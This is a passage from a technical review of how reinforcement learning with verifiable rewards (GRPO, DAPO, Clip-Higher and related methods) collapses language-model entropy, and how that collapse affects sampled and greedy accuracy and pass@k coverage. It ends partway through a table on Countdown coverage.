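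A GRPO update also changes the logits of the tokens it did not sample. When it rewards token k, it lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. This adds a baseline to the formula:

ΔH ≈ −α (Sₖ − S̄)

Here α is the learning rate times the advantage, assuming the samples come from the current policy, and S̄ is the probability-weighted average of the scores Sᵢ. In the three-option example, S̄ is 0.17. Sampling and rewarding the first option lowers entropy by 0.14 for each unit of α, while sampling and rewarding the third raises it by 0.32. The third option's effect is more than twice as large, but the model samples the first option seven times as often.

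If all three options had the same advantage whenever the model sampled them, these effects would cancel exactly. Wang and colleagues prove this for any number of options. Sampling likely tokens more often therefore isn't enough to lower entropy. To first order, entropy falls only if likely tokens tend to have higher advantages, because they appear more often in answers that score above their group's average.

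In the training run that Wang and colleagues monitored, the covariance between a token's advantage and its Sₖ − S̄ tended to have the sign that lowers entropy. They suggest that the model tends to reach correct answers through "safe", high-probability choices, while exploratory choices are more often wrong. If so, entropy collapse depends on the model and the questions as well as the algorithm, and a model whose most confident choices were usually wrong would at first gain entropy from the same training.

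Hao and colleagues sort token updates into four cases:

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with positive advantage | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| Answer with negative advantage | entropy rises | entropy falls |

Experiments by several groups agree with the table. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, derived the same rule from whether the training gradient points toward higher or lower entropy. They then tested each case separately, counting tokens with probability above 0.7 as likely and below 0.3 as unlikely, and entropy moved in the predicted direction every time. Wang and colleagues left selected tokens of positive-advantage answers out of the update. Entropy grew out of control when they removed the tokens that should lower it, and kept falling when they removed those that should raise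 it.

Because the model samples likely tokens most of the time, training on answers with a positive advantage mainly lowers entropy, and training on answers with a negative advantage mainly raises it. Hao and colleagues confirmed this by training on each kind of answer separately. Entropy collapsed rapidly with only positive answers and stayed high with only negative ones.

Ordinary GRPO trains on both right and wrong answers, and the advantages in each group add up to zero. If right and wrong answers contained the same mixture of likely and unlikely tokens, their effects on entropy would roughly cancel. Xu and colleagues added up the estimated entropy changes of all tokens during GRPO training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The total was strongly negative over the first 50 steps and then approached zero.

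All of these analyses make the simplifying assumption that each token's logits are independent. Wang and colleagues argue that the effects of single tokens add up when the learning rate is small, and they cite agreement with their training runs, but they describe a rigorous theory of shared parameters as an open problem. Hao and colleagues and Xu and colleagues also multiply the term ln p + H by different factors, so their formulas agree more on the direction of an entropy change than on its size.

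### Clipping and Clip-Higher

The clipping rule in GRPO also treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. The algorithm usually makes several updates from one batch of samples (16 in *DAPO*). At each update, it computes the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled the batch. With the usual clipping range of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8.

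These limits are symmetric as ratios but have unequal effects. In the example from *DAPO*, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops its contribution. A token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to be clipped, which is impossible, so it could rise to 0.999 on the same batch. In log-odds, the rare token's maximum gain is less than 0.2, while the likely token's gain would be 4.7. The upper limit cannot affect any token that starts above 0.83. Consistent with this, *DAPO* reports that the tokens that met the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

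Under this rule, it takes many batches to make a rare token likely. If its probability grew by the full 20% on every batch, it would need 22 batches to rise from 1% to more than 50%. This assumes that the model samples the token in every batch and that the token always has a positive advantage, which is optimistic for a token that starts at 1%.

Clip-Higher, the remedy introduced in *DAPO*, raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. A token with probability 0.01 can then reach 0.0128 in one batch, and needs at least 16 batches to grow from 1% to more than 50%. The extra updates this allows are mostly to unlikely tokens in good answers, which is one of the two cases that raise entropy. Cui and colleagues measured an average covariance of about −0.03 for these tokens.

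Loosening the lower limit would have the opposite effect, because training could then lower the probabilities of unlikely tokens in bad answers further. *DAPO* leaves this limit unchanged to avoid driving those probabilities to zero. Hao and colleagues varied the two limits separately and found that loosening the upper one slowed or reversed the fall in entropy, while loosening the lower one made it worse. The ordinary rule therefore blocks some updates that would raise entropy and some that would lower it, and its net effect depends on which are more common.

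Chen and colleagues object that raising the upper limit for every token, as Clip-Higher does, also lets already likely tokens become more likely. Their alternative loosens the limit for unlikely tokens and tightens it for likely ones. The ordinary limit already failed to restrain tokens with probability above 0.83, so Clip-Higher does not cause the problem for those tokens. Unlike Clip-Higher, a limit that tightens as probability rises can restrain them.

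Clipping is not the main cause of entropy collapse. Xu and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO, which makes eight updates per batch, with a version that makes only one. With a single update, the ratio is always 1, so nothing is clipped, yet entropy fell in almost the same way. Hao and colleagues widened the clipping limits until almost nothing was clipped, and GRPO still tended toward collapse. Clip-Higher mainly counteracts the collapse by allowing more updates that raise entropy, while likely tokens continue to appear disproportionately in rewarded answers.

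### Correct answers that training never samples

The token-level formulas do not cover questions with several correct answers or lines of reasoning, some of which training never samples. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, prove two results about whole answers in a simplified setting. The base model writes a set of samples, and a program gives a reward of 1 to the correct answers among them. Every other answer gets 0, including correct answers that were not sampled. Training then reaches the ideal end point described earlier, where each answer's probability is proportional to p · exp(r/β).

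The first result is a selection bias. Of two correct answers, the one with the higher probability under the base model is at least as likely to gain probability, because it is more likely to be sampled. The second result is a reinforcement bias. If the samples include every correct answer, each one gains probability in proportion to its previous probability.

Suppose one correct answer has a probability of 0.30, another has 0.03, wrong answers share the remaining 0.67, and β is 1. In 16 samples, the common correct answer has a 99.7% chance of appearing at least once, while the rare one has only a 39% chance. If both appear, training raises their probabilities to 0.52 and 0.05. If only the common one appears, its probability rises to 0.54 and the rare one's falls to 0.02, even though both are equally correct.

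The reinforcement bias, which Gai and colleagues describe as sharpening, leaves the distribution among correct answers as varied as before. The common answer gains ten times as much probability as the rare one, so the ratio between them stays at 10 to 1. In this setting only the selection bias changes the ratio, which becomes 27 to 1 when the rare answer is missing from the samples.

The proof covers a single set of samples from the base model, but GRPO draws new samples at every step. Repeating the process from the new probabilities would reduce the rare answer's chance of appearing among 16 samples from 39% to 27%. Each time the answer doesn't appear, it becomes less likely to appear in the next round, even though training never penalised it.

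## How entropy fell in measured training runs

Unless researchers take steps to prevent it, policy entropy in RLVR usually drops steeply at the start of training and then levels off near zero. Accuracy tends to rise over the same steps, so some researchers have treated entropy as something a model gives up in exchange for accuracy, but later runs reached similar accuracy with very different entropies. The uncertainty of individual tokens and the variety of final answers, when measured separately, can move in opposite directions.

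### Majority votes in 2024

Early evidence that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's outputs came from scoring sampled answers rather than measuring entropy. In 2024, *DeepSeekMath* compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model before and after reinforcement learning, using samples at temperature 0.7. Reinforcement learning raised majority-vote accuracy, the share of problems on which the most common sampled answer is correct. It did not raise pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Both results held on school arithmetic and competition problems.

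Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. In 64 samples, the right answer is almost certain to appear at least once, but the wrong one will usually win a vote among the samples. If training raises the right answer's probability to 50%, the right answer will usually win the vote, but its chance of appearing at least once barely changes.

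Narrowing could explain part of this result. With few samples, concentrating probability on the most common answer makes the vote less noisy. With many samples, the vote already returns the most common answer, so accuracy can improve further only if a right answer becomes more common than a wrong one on some problems. That would be a preference change at the level of answers. However, narrowing at individual tokens can also change which answers are more common, as in the earlier example with two kinds of check.

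### Collapse on a 32-billion-parameter model

In March 2025, *DAPO* tracked entropy while training Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems. Under ordinary GRPO, entropy fell quickly, and the answers to some problems became nearly identical. The share of problems that the model always answered correctly also kept growing, so fewer problems in each batch contributed to the update.

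Raising the upper clipping limit kept entropy higher but accounted for only a small part of the improvement from ordinary GRPO to the final system. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, ordinary GRPO scored 30% and the final system scored 50%. When the developers added their techniques one at a time, the higher clipping limit raised the score from 36% to 38%, and replacing problems whose answers were all right or all wrong raised it from 42% to 50%. These gains may depend on the order in which the techniques were added, so the higher limit might have mattered more at another point in the sequence.

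The sampling behind these scores was already fairly close to greedy decoding. *DAPO* evaluated at temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.7, so the model drew only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 70%. If a token had a probability of 70% or more, the model always chose it. For example, if "Wait" and "So" were the only options, raising the probability of "Wait" from 69% to 71% would raise the rate of checking from 69% to 100%.

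### Eleven base models and a fitted curve

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math families on mathematics and code. The models had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and training used no entropy bonus and no penalty for drifting from a reference model. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By update 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

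*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) describes the same two stages, a fast rise in accuracy with falling entropy, then a plateau. It reports that during the plateau, over 99% of tokens changed in probability by less than 0.06 after an update.

Cui and colleagues found that one formula fitted the relationship between accuracy R and entropy H throughout each run:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

The quantity exp(H) is the number of equally likely options that would have entropy H. It equals 1 when the model is certain and 2 when two tokens are equally likely. In the formula, accuracy rises linearly as this effective number of options falls, gaining a for each option lost. Accuracy is highest at zero entropy, where it equals b − a. The coefficient b has no separate meaning, because the effective number of options can never be zero.

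For example, if a is 0.1 and b is 0.5, accuracy is 23% at an entropy of 1 nat, 34% at 0.5 and 40% at zero. The first half-nat drop in entropy adds about 11 points, and the second adds only 6 or 7. Under this formula, accuracy can barely rise any further once entropy is close to zero.

The fit was good enough for forecasting. Cui and colleagues estimated the parameters a and b for the Qwen2.5 models from the first 36 steps, about 15% of the run, and predicted accuracy over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in code. For the final score, it was 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in code. Three different training algorithms gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B. The values of a and b changed smoothly with model size and depended on the training data.

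However, the formula gives the accuracy at a certain entropy, not at a certain training step, and it cannot show that the fall in entropy caused the gain in accuracy. Both quantities changed quickly at first and slowly later, so a curve with two free coefficients could fit them even if neither change caused the other.

Cui and colleagues caution that the relationship may not be universal, because other groups saw different entropy patterns with different starting models or with training data from another policy. They also attribute the ceiling to letting entropy run out, not to a built-in limit of reinforcement learning.

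### Similar accuracy at very different entropies

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy still rises when entropy is kept from falling. They measured the model's entropy at about 0.37 nats on 1,000 training prompts, and added an entropy bonus to the training objective whenever entropy dropped below that value. Entropy fell sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of the run without the bonus.

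They also trained the same model in many other ways. The table gives a selection, with accuracy averaged over 64 samples per question.

| Training method | Entropy (nats) | Five mathematics benchmarks | LiveCodeBench (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 0.37 | 20.4% | 3.6% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 7.9% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 12.4% |
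| Bonus to hold entropy near its starting value | 0.309 | 45.4% | 6.3% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 5.9% |
| No tokens with negative advantage | 0.015 | 42.3% | 10.9% |
| No tokens with positive advantage | 0.884 | 42.7% | 3.6% |

The trained models' highest entropy is 60 times their lowest, but their average accuracy in mathematics differs by only about 3 points. Every method more than doubled the original accuracy. This is strong evidence that a large gain in accuracy does not require a large loss of entropy, at least for this model and training set. It doesn't refute the fitted curve, which applies to runs without entropy control.

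Jin and colleagues found that lower entropy went strongly with higher accuracy on code, but not on every benchmark. The rank correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, between −0.15 and +0.42 on the five mathematics benchmarks, and +0.63 on a test of instruction following.

The training data contained only mathematics, so the improvement in code may be partly due to narrowing. With four updates per batch, average accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose from 3.6% to 12.4%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose only from 30% to 35%. That pattern would appear if the model became more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. The test doesn't distinguish narrowing from a preference change on those problems.

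### What changes the speed of the fall

Jin and colleagues identify three influences on entropy: the clipping limits, the number of updates per batch and the diversity of the training data. Their clipping results agree with those of Hao and colleagues.

Extra updates made entropy change faster in whichever direction it was already moving, including upward under Clip-Higher. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, also found that entropy collapsed faster with more updates per batch. But in the comparison by Xu and colleagues, the number of updates made almost no difference. Repeated updates can therefore speed up collapse in some runs without being its root cause.

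Jin and colleagues varied the diversity of the training data by using subsets of a set of about 17,000 problems. Smaller subsets led to lower entropy, and subsets of similar problems usually led to lower entropy than random subsets of the same size. Yet a model trained on 616 problems performed about as well as one trained on the full set, which is further evidence that entropy and accuracy can vary separately.

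The temperature used to generate training answers also affects entropy. He et al. started from reasoning models that had learned to write long solutions by imitating DeepSeek-R1. At a temperature of 0.6, entropy was low from the start on mathematics and soon became low on code. They chose a temperature of 1 instead, which gave lower test accuracy early in training but larger gains later. Larger batches and more answers per problem had only minor effects.

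In their runs, faster entropy collapse generally went with worse test performance. Jin and colleagues found weak correlations in mathematics, which suggests that this may not hold for every model and training method. Entropy alone is therefore poor evidence of whether a run has succeeded or failed.

### Token entropy and answer entropy

A model can word its solution in thousands of ways and still reach the same result. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, therefore measured entropy both for tokens and for final answers. They sampled 32 solutions per question before and after training, averaged the entropy over tokens, and then computed the entropy of the extracted answers:

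H(answer) = −Σⱼ fⱼ ln fⱼ

Here fⱼ is the share of samples that end in answer j, whether right or wrong. Incomplete solutions count together as one answer.

In every comparison, reinforcement learning raised accuracy and lowered answer entropy. Token entropy fell in some models but rose in two, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the ProRL project and the 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO:

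| | ProRL, before | ProRL, after | DAPO, before | DAPO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Answer entropy | 1.30 | 0.66 | 1.61 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy | 54.5% | 65.4% | 43.0% | 61.3% |
| Tokens per solution | 10,422 | 6,479 | 1,426 | 4,989 |

The developers of both models used techniques meant to prevent entropy collapse, including separate upper and lower clipping limits. Token entropy stayed up, but the final answers still became more concentrated.

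A standard identity explains how this can happen. The final answer is part of the text, so the entropy of the whole text splits into two terms:

H(text) = H(answer) + H(text | answer)

The last term measures how much the text still varies once the answer is fixed. The entropy of the whole text is also the sum of the token entropies along it, averaged over samples. For the DAPO model, multiplying average token entropy by average length gives roughly 260 nats before training and 1,450 afterwards. The answer accounts for less than 2 nats both times. Nearly all of the token entropy therefore comes from variation in how the model reaches its answer, and it can grow while the answers converge.

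Answer entropy, unlike average token entropy, limits how far the model's answers can be spread out. It is the average of −ln fⱼ over the answers, and the most common answer has the smallest −ln fⱼ. If that answer has a share f, then

H(answer) ≥ −ln f, so f ≥ exp(−H(answer))

This bound also holds for averages over questions, because exp(−H) is convex. For ProRL, the most common answer must make up at least 27% of samples on average before training and at least 52% afterwards. For DAPO, the minimum rises from 20% to 54%. These figures assume natural logarithms.

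Some behaviours, such as giving the correct result, depend only on the final answer. If the most common answer to a prompt shows such a behaviour, the behaviour's sampled rate on that prompt is at least exp(−H), where H is the entropy of the final answer. Otherwise, the rate is at most 1 − exp(−H). As H approaches zero, the rate must approach 0% or 100%, even if the wording still varies. The greedy output usually matches the most common answer when H is near zero, but the bound does not guarantee it.

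Answer entropy is less useful for a behaviour that the answer does not reveal. A model could always answer 16 and still check its work in only half of its samples. The relevant measure would be the entropy of the choice between checking and not checking, which can be calculated from the sampled rate of checking on each prompt.

Models can rank differently on token entropy and answer entropy. Wu and colleagues compared Skywork-OR1 and AceReason, two 7-billion-parameter models trained from the same starting point. Skywork-OR1 had lower token entropy (0.16 against 0.23) but higher answer entropy (0.54 against 0.50). The difference in answer entropy is small, though Skywork-OR1's was higher on all five benchmarks.

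A model's answers can become more concentrated without becoming more correct. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) measured answer entropy over 256 responses per question for two small Qwen2.5 models and found that it fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the base model almost never answered correctly. On hard questions, the trained models often concentrated on wrong answers. Jin and colleagues found a related effect in token probabilities. GRPO raised the average probability of tokens in both right and wrong solutions, and the gap between the two shrank. Narrowing of the output distribution would produce this kind of confidence in wrong answers.

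### Questions gained and lost

Concentration can also make rare correct answers disappear. Wu and colleagues counted the questions that each model solved at least once, then compared each trained model with its starting point, question by question. They used up to 8,192 samples per question in mathematics and up to 2,048 on most other benchmarks, but fewer for some models, including 256 for OLMo.

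| Trained model | Solved by both | Only after training | Only before training | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
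| OLMo-2 1B, mathematics only | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| Kangheng-OVR 7B, images and text | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Every trained model lost more questions than it gained, although some of the differences are tiny. Most questions stayed in the first column, where training could still make a large practical difference. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of questions in a single attempt and its base model only 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting legs, ProRL solved 28% of questions with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the base model 40%.

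Some changes must be due to chance, because a model that solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average will fail all 8,192 about 37% of the time. But between two equally capable models, chance alone would produce about as many losses as gains, so it cannot easily explain 163 losses against 36 gains.

Wu and colleagues also compared the models in a way that doesn't depend on finding a rare success, by measuring the probability each model assigned to solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Compared with the base model, ProRL assigned these solutions a lower probability on questions that only the base model had solved, and a higher probability on questions that only ProRL had solved.

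The sampling settings, temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 for both models, may exaggerate the losses. If the software applies temperature before top-p, these settings remove the less likely of two options once the more likely one exceeds about 85% at temperature 1. Training that raises the more likely option from 80% to 90% could therefore make a solution impossible to sample, even though the model still gives the necessary token a probability of 10%.

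The losses can also build up gradually. When Wu and colleagues tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model during DAPO training, pass@256 on one set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 steps. The model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 at step 30, and had gained 5 and lost 61 by step 300. In a separate comparison using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, supervised training on worked solutions maintained or increased the number of solved problems on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four.

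### Rising and exploding entropy

Entropy can also rise too far. In the narrowing formula, a rise corresponds to an exponent below 1, which moves a 98% rate of checking back towards 60%. With a full vocabulary, a large enough rise makes irrelevant tokens more likely, and the text eventually stops making sense.

*DAPO* describes one cause of an unwanted rise in entropy. Ordinary GRPO gives every answer the same total weight, so each token in a long answer counts for less than a token in a short one. As a result, training did too little to discourage very long answers full of gibberish and repetition, and both entropy and answer length grew. Weighting all tokens equally corrected this.

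Entropy bonuses can have the same result. A small bonus may fail to stop a collapse, while a large one rewards randomness so much that entropy explodes. He and colleagues found that the right strength was hard to choose in advance because it depended heavily on the training data. They adjusted it during training to keep entropy above a target, and Jin and colleagues later used the same method to hold entropy near its starting value.

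Both failures appeared in a project to train a search agent, a model that answers questions by running several searches and reading the results. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes five versions of the agent, based on a model with 4 billion parameters. In the first, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. The agent's attempts at each question became so similar that they earned nearly equal rewards, and learning stalled.

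The next two versions added a fixed entropy bonus. Entropy either collapsed again or rose sharply until the text was incoherent, depending on the strength of the bonus. Clip-Higher then delayed the collapse without preventing it. The fifth version added Clip-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues that blocks updates on a few tokens with a high covariance. Entropy oscillated and settled slowly, from about 0.73 to 0.64 by step 750.

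Verma's account extends the pattern beyond mathematics and code, but it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison because it comes from one developer's project, and he logged entropy at only a few points and interpolated between them. He also warns against judging a run by entropy alone. In some of his other runs, results improved while entropy was low, and in one run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high while accuracy fluctuated.

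### What makes two entropy figures comparable

Measured entropy depends on the prompts used. Cui and colleagues measured it on batches of training problems, while Wu and colleagues used benchmark questions. Jin and colleagues found that training lowered entropy more on prompts similar to the training data than on others, so the same checkpoint can have collapsed entropy on one set of prompts and fairly high entropy on another.

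Temperature can affect measured entropy as much as training does. A choice between two tokens at 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33 nats at temperature 1 but only 0.12 at temperature 0.6. A report therefore needs to state both the temperature used to generate the text and the temperature used in the entropy formula, since they may differ. It should also state whether the calculation includes tokens that a top-p limit removes.

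The method of averaging entropy can change both the size and the direction of a result. Suppose a model writes one solution of 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 nats and another of 900 tokens with an average of 0.1. Averaging within each solution first gives 0.30, while pooling all the tokens gives 0.14. If training shortens the long solution to 300 tokens without changing either solution's average, the first method still gives 0.30, but the pooled figure rises to 0.20.

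## Sampled and greedy results compared across temperatures

If reinforcement learning mostly widens the gaps between a model's logits, the model's sampled scores should move toward its greedy scores, and temperature should affect its scores less than before training. Raising the temperature should also undo much of the change. There is little direct evidence for these predictions. A full test would score a series of checkpoints from one run with greedy decoding and at several temperatures, then compare the results prompt by prompt. Researchers have run parts of this test, mostly as side experiments. The clearest case of convergence comes from supervised training.

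### Temperature matters less after training

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by RLVR, mainly to find out which problems each could solve given many attempts. In an appendix, they varied the sampling temperature. The base model did worse above temperature 1, where its text became more random and less coherent, while the trained model's performance stayed fairly stable. They used 0.6 for their main experiments because both models did well there.

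Wider logit gaps would produce this pattern. If training doubled every gap, temperatures from 0.6 to 1.2 would affect the trained model the way temperatures from 0.3 to 0.6 affect the base model. The trained model would then never reach the range where the base model's text becomes incoherent.

The drop above temperature 1 can be steep because a vocabulary contains so many irrelevant tokens. Suppose the best token has a probability of 0.99 and 1,000 irrelevant tokens share the other 0.01. At temperature 1.25, their share rises to 9%. If training had doubled the logit gaps between the best token and the others, their share would be only about 0.001%. The top-p limit of 0.95 that Yue and colleagues used in their main experiments removes all of these tokens at temperature 1. At 1.25, it keeps some of them because the best token's probability falls below 95%.

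Stability across temperatures does not show that a model kept its old preferences, because a model that had become confident in a newly learned method would also be insensitive to temperature. RLVR also often samples its training answers at temperature 1, as Yue and colleagues did, so an answer spoiled by a stray token tends to earn a lower reward. Training therefore directly favours outputs that remain correct when sampled at that temperature.

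### The effective-temperature confound

Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, report scores for both greedy decoding and sampling at temperature 0.8. They used supervised learning to train models to predict the tokens of worked solutions, and added a penalty on the entropy of each next-token distribution. A stronger penalty pushes the model harder toward certainty.

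The table compares training without the penalty to training with the strongest penalty tested. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, MBPP contains short Python programming tasks, and MATH contains competition mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Penalty | Greedy | Sampled | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | none | 49.1% | 38.3% | 10.9 |
| GSM8K | strongest | 58.2% | 57.3% | 0.9 |
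| MBPP | none | 52.7% | 42.2% | 10.5 |
| MBPP | strongest | 53.8% | 51.5% | 2.3 |
| MATH | none | 42.0% | 37.0% | 5.0 |
| MATH | strongest | 46.7% | 46.8% | −0.1 |

The gap between greedy and sampled accuracy nearly disappears on two benchmarks and shrinks by more than three quarters on the third. The figures Dhanakshirur and colleagues report for MATH with the strongest penalty slightly contradict their statement that greedy decoding always scored higher, but the difference is well within the variation between training runs.

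A sampled score at a fixed temperature depends on both the model's preferences and its effective temperature. Sampling a more concentrated distribution at a temperature of 0.8 has much the same effect as sampling the original distribution at a lower temperature. A higher sampled score could therefore mean that the model has better preferences, or only that its effective temperature is lower. Greedy scores avoid this problem because temperature never changes which token is most probable.

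The greedy score of the model trained without the penalty helps estimate how much of the penalty's sampled gain could come from a lower effective temperature, rather than from changes in which tokens the model prefers. On GSM8K, the penalty raised sampled accuracy from 38% to 57%. The unpenalised model scored 49% with greedy decoding, so the remaining 8 points probably reflect changes in token preference. On MBPP, the sampled score with the strongest penalty was still below the unpenalised model's greedy score, so a lower effective temperature could explain the whole gain. These estimates are rough because some temperature between zero and 0.8 might give a better score than greedy decoding.

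Dhanakshirur and colleagues favour a different explanation for the sampled gains, which were about twice the greedy gains when they chose the best penalty for each decoding method. They argue that the penalty removes probability from wrong answers, and that this shows up in sampled results but mostly not in greedy ones. But a lower effective temperature also removes probability from wrong answers whenever the greedy output is right, so both explanations predict larger gains under sampling. Scoring the unpenalised model at several lower temperatures would help distinguish between them.

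The samples came from the full distribution, with no top-p limit, because such a limit discards the unlikely tokens that the penalty is meant to suppress. A top-p limit also brings sampling closer to greedy decoding, so a study that uses one will tend to find a smaller initial gap between sampled and greedy rates, which leaves less room for convergence.

These experiments show convergence in real language models as entropy falls, but they don't show how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning comes from the same effect. The training loss rewarded low entropy directly, whereas RLVR lowers it indirectly. The penalty also changed greedy accuracy, so it did more than narrow the distribution. When the GSM8K training data contained final numbers without worked solutions, the strongest penalty cut greedy accuracy from 11.2% to 5.6%.

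### Greedy and sampled gains in a 3D detector

An example from outside language shows that the same system can score differently under sampled and greedy decoding. In *On the Feasibility and Opportunity of Autoregressive 3D Object Detection*, Huang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) built a model that finds objects in laser scans of streets and writes them out as a sequence of tokens, from the nearest object to the farthest. Ten tokens describe each object's class, position, size, direction and velocity.

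After supervised training, greedy decoding scored 65.8 on F1, which combines precision (the share of reported objects that are real) with recall (the share of real objects that the model reports). Beam search, which keeps several candidate sequences and picks the most probable, scored 66.1. Nucleus sampling, which draws at random within a top-p limit of 0.95, scored 61.9. Greedy decoding and sampling differed mainly in precision (74.9% versus 67.1%), so random draws added many objects that weren't there.

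The part of the model that writes the tokens was then trained with GRPO, using a reward based on how well the predicted boxes overlapped the real ones. Greedy F1 rose from 65.8 to 66.7, mostly because the model missed fewer objects. Greedy output can't change if training only narrows each distribution around its most probable token, so training must have changed the most probable token in at least one position.

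That gain of 0.9 points is small next to the 3.9 points by which greedy decoding outscored sampling before GRPO. If training also closed that gap, the sampled score would rise by 4.8 points, about five times the gain under greedy decoding.

### The instability of greedy scores

Effective temperature does not affect a greedy score, but a small change in token probabilities can change it abruptly. Suppose one token decides whether a behaviour appears on a prompt, and training moves its probability from 51% to 49%. The sampled rate on that prompt falls by 2 percentage points, while the greedy result switches from yes to no. If a benchmark contains many near-ties, a small change to the model can therefore change the greedy rate substantially.

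Dhanakshirur and colleagues trained the same GSM8K model five times without the penalty, changing only the random starting values of the trainable parameters and the order of the data. Greedy accuracy ranged from 46.2% to 50.8%, a difference of 23 problems out of 500. On 200 MATH problems, average greedy accuracy went up and down as the penalty grew (42.0%, 45.8%, 44.0%, 47.2%, 46.7%), while sampled accuracy rose at every step (37.0%, 41.8%, 43.5%, 45.0%, 46.8%).

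Without the penalty, greedy accuracy varied more between training runs than sampled accuracy on GSM8K (standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.2 points), but less on MATH (0.7 and 1.2 points). These estimates are rough because each is based on only three to five runs.

The floating-point differences mentioned earlier can also change a greedy result when two tokens are nearly tied. Narrowing the distribution should make these changes rarer because it widens the gaps between the top tokens, as long as rounding errors don't grow with them. Greedy scores may therefore be least repeatable for the base model, whose greedy output investigators most need to know.

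Greedy results are all-or-nothing, which may also cause trouble during training. Unlike GRPO, ReMax uses the greedy answer's reward as the baseline when it computes each sampled answer's advantage. Yue and colleagues tested six algorithms and found that ReMax scored slightly lower than most of the others. They suggest that its baseline jumps between 0 and 1 and makes the updates unstable, but they did not test this explanation separately.

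### Raising the temperature to match entropy

If training only widened every logit gap by the same factor, a higher temperature would undo it, and the original and trained models would then get the same score with any number of attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this approximately. They measured the output entropy of Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0.6 on each benchmark, then raised the temperature of a version trained by the SimpleRL-Zoo project until its entropy roughly matched.

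On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the trained model's entropy was 0.22 at temperature 0.6. Raising the temperature to 0.9 increased it to 0.47, matching the base model's entropy at 0.6. With repeated attempts, the trained model solved slightly more problems at the higher temperature, but still fewer than the base model. Yue and colleagues conclude that lower entropy contributes to the narrower range of problems the trained model can solve, but doesn't fully explain it.

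The two temperatures also give a rough estimate of the narrowing, since raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 offsets a 1.5-fold increase in the logit gaps. Suppose the base model chooses "Wait" over "So" with a probability of 60% at temperature 1 and 66% at 0.6. Multiplying the logit gap by 1.5 would raise the probability at 0.6 only to 73%. A much larger increase, say from 66% to 98%, would require stronger narrowing at that token or a change in preference.

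The failure to recover the base model's performance by changing the temperature rules out uniform narrowing, but it does not prove that the model learned something. Training may widen the logit gaps between options by different factors at different tokens without changing the order of the options. For example, suppose training raises "Wait" from 60% to 98%, which multiplies the logit gap by 9.6, and leaves another choice at 90% to 10%. A temperature of 9.6 would undo the first change but turn the second choice into 56% to 44%. A temperature chosen to match average entropy would leave "Wait" too likely and make the other choice too random.

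### Why a higher temperature did not restore lost solutions

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied Countdown, a task in which the model must combine three or four numbers with basic arithmetic, using each once, to reach a target. A program can list every correct solution to a Countdown problem. Zhou and Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an algorithm that works like GRPO but estimates advantages with a second network.

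The evaluation used 320 samples for each of 150 test problems, drawn at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9. Coverage is the share of a problem's correct solutions that appear at least once in the samples, averaged over problems.

| Training step | Accuracy of one sample | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 33.7% |
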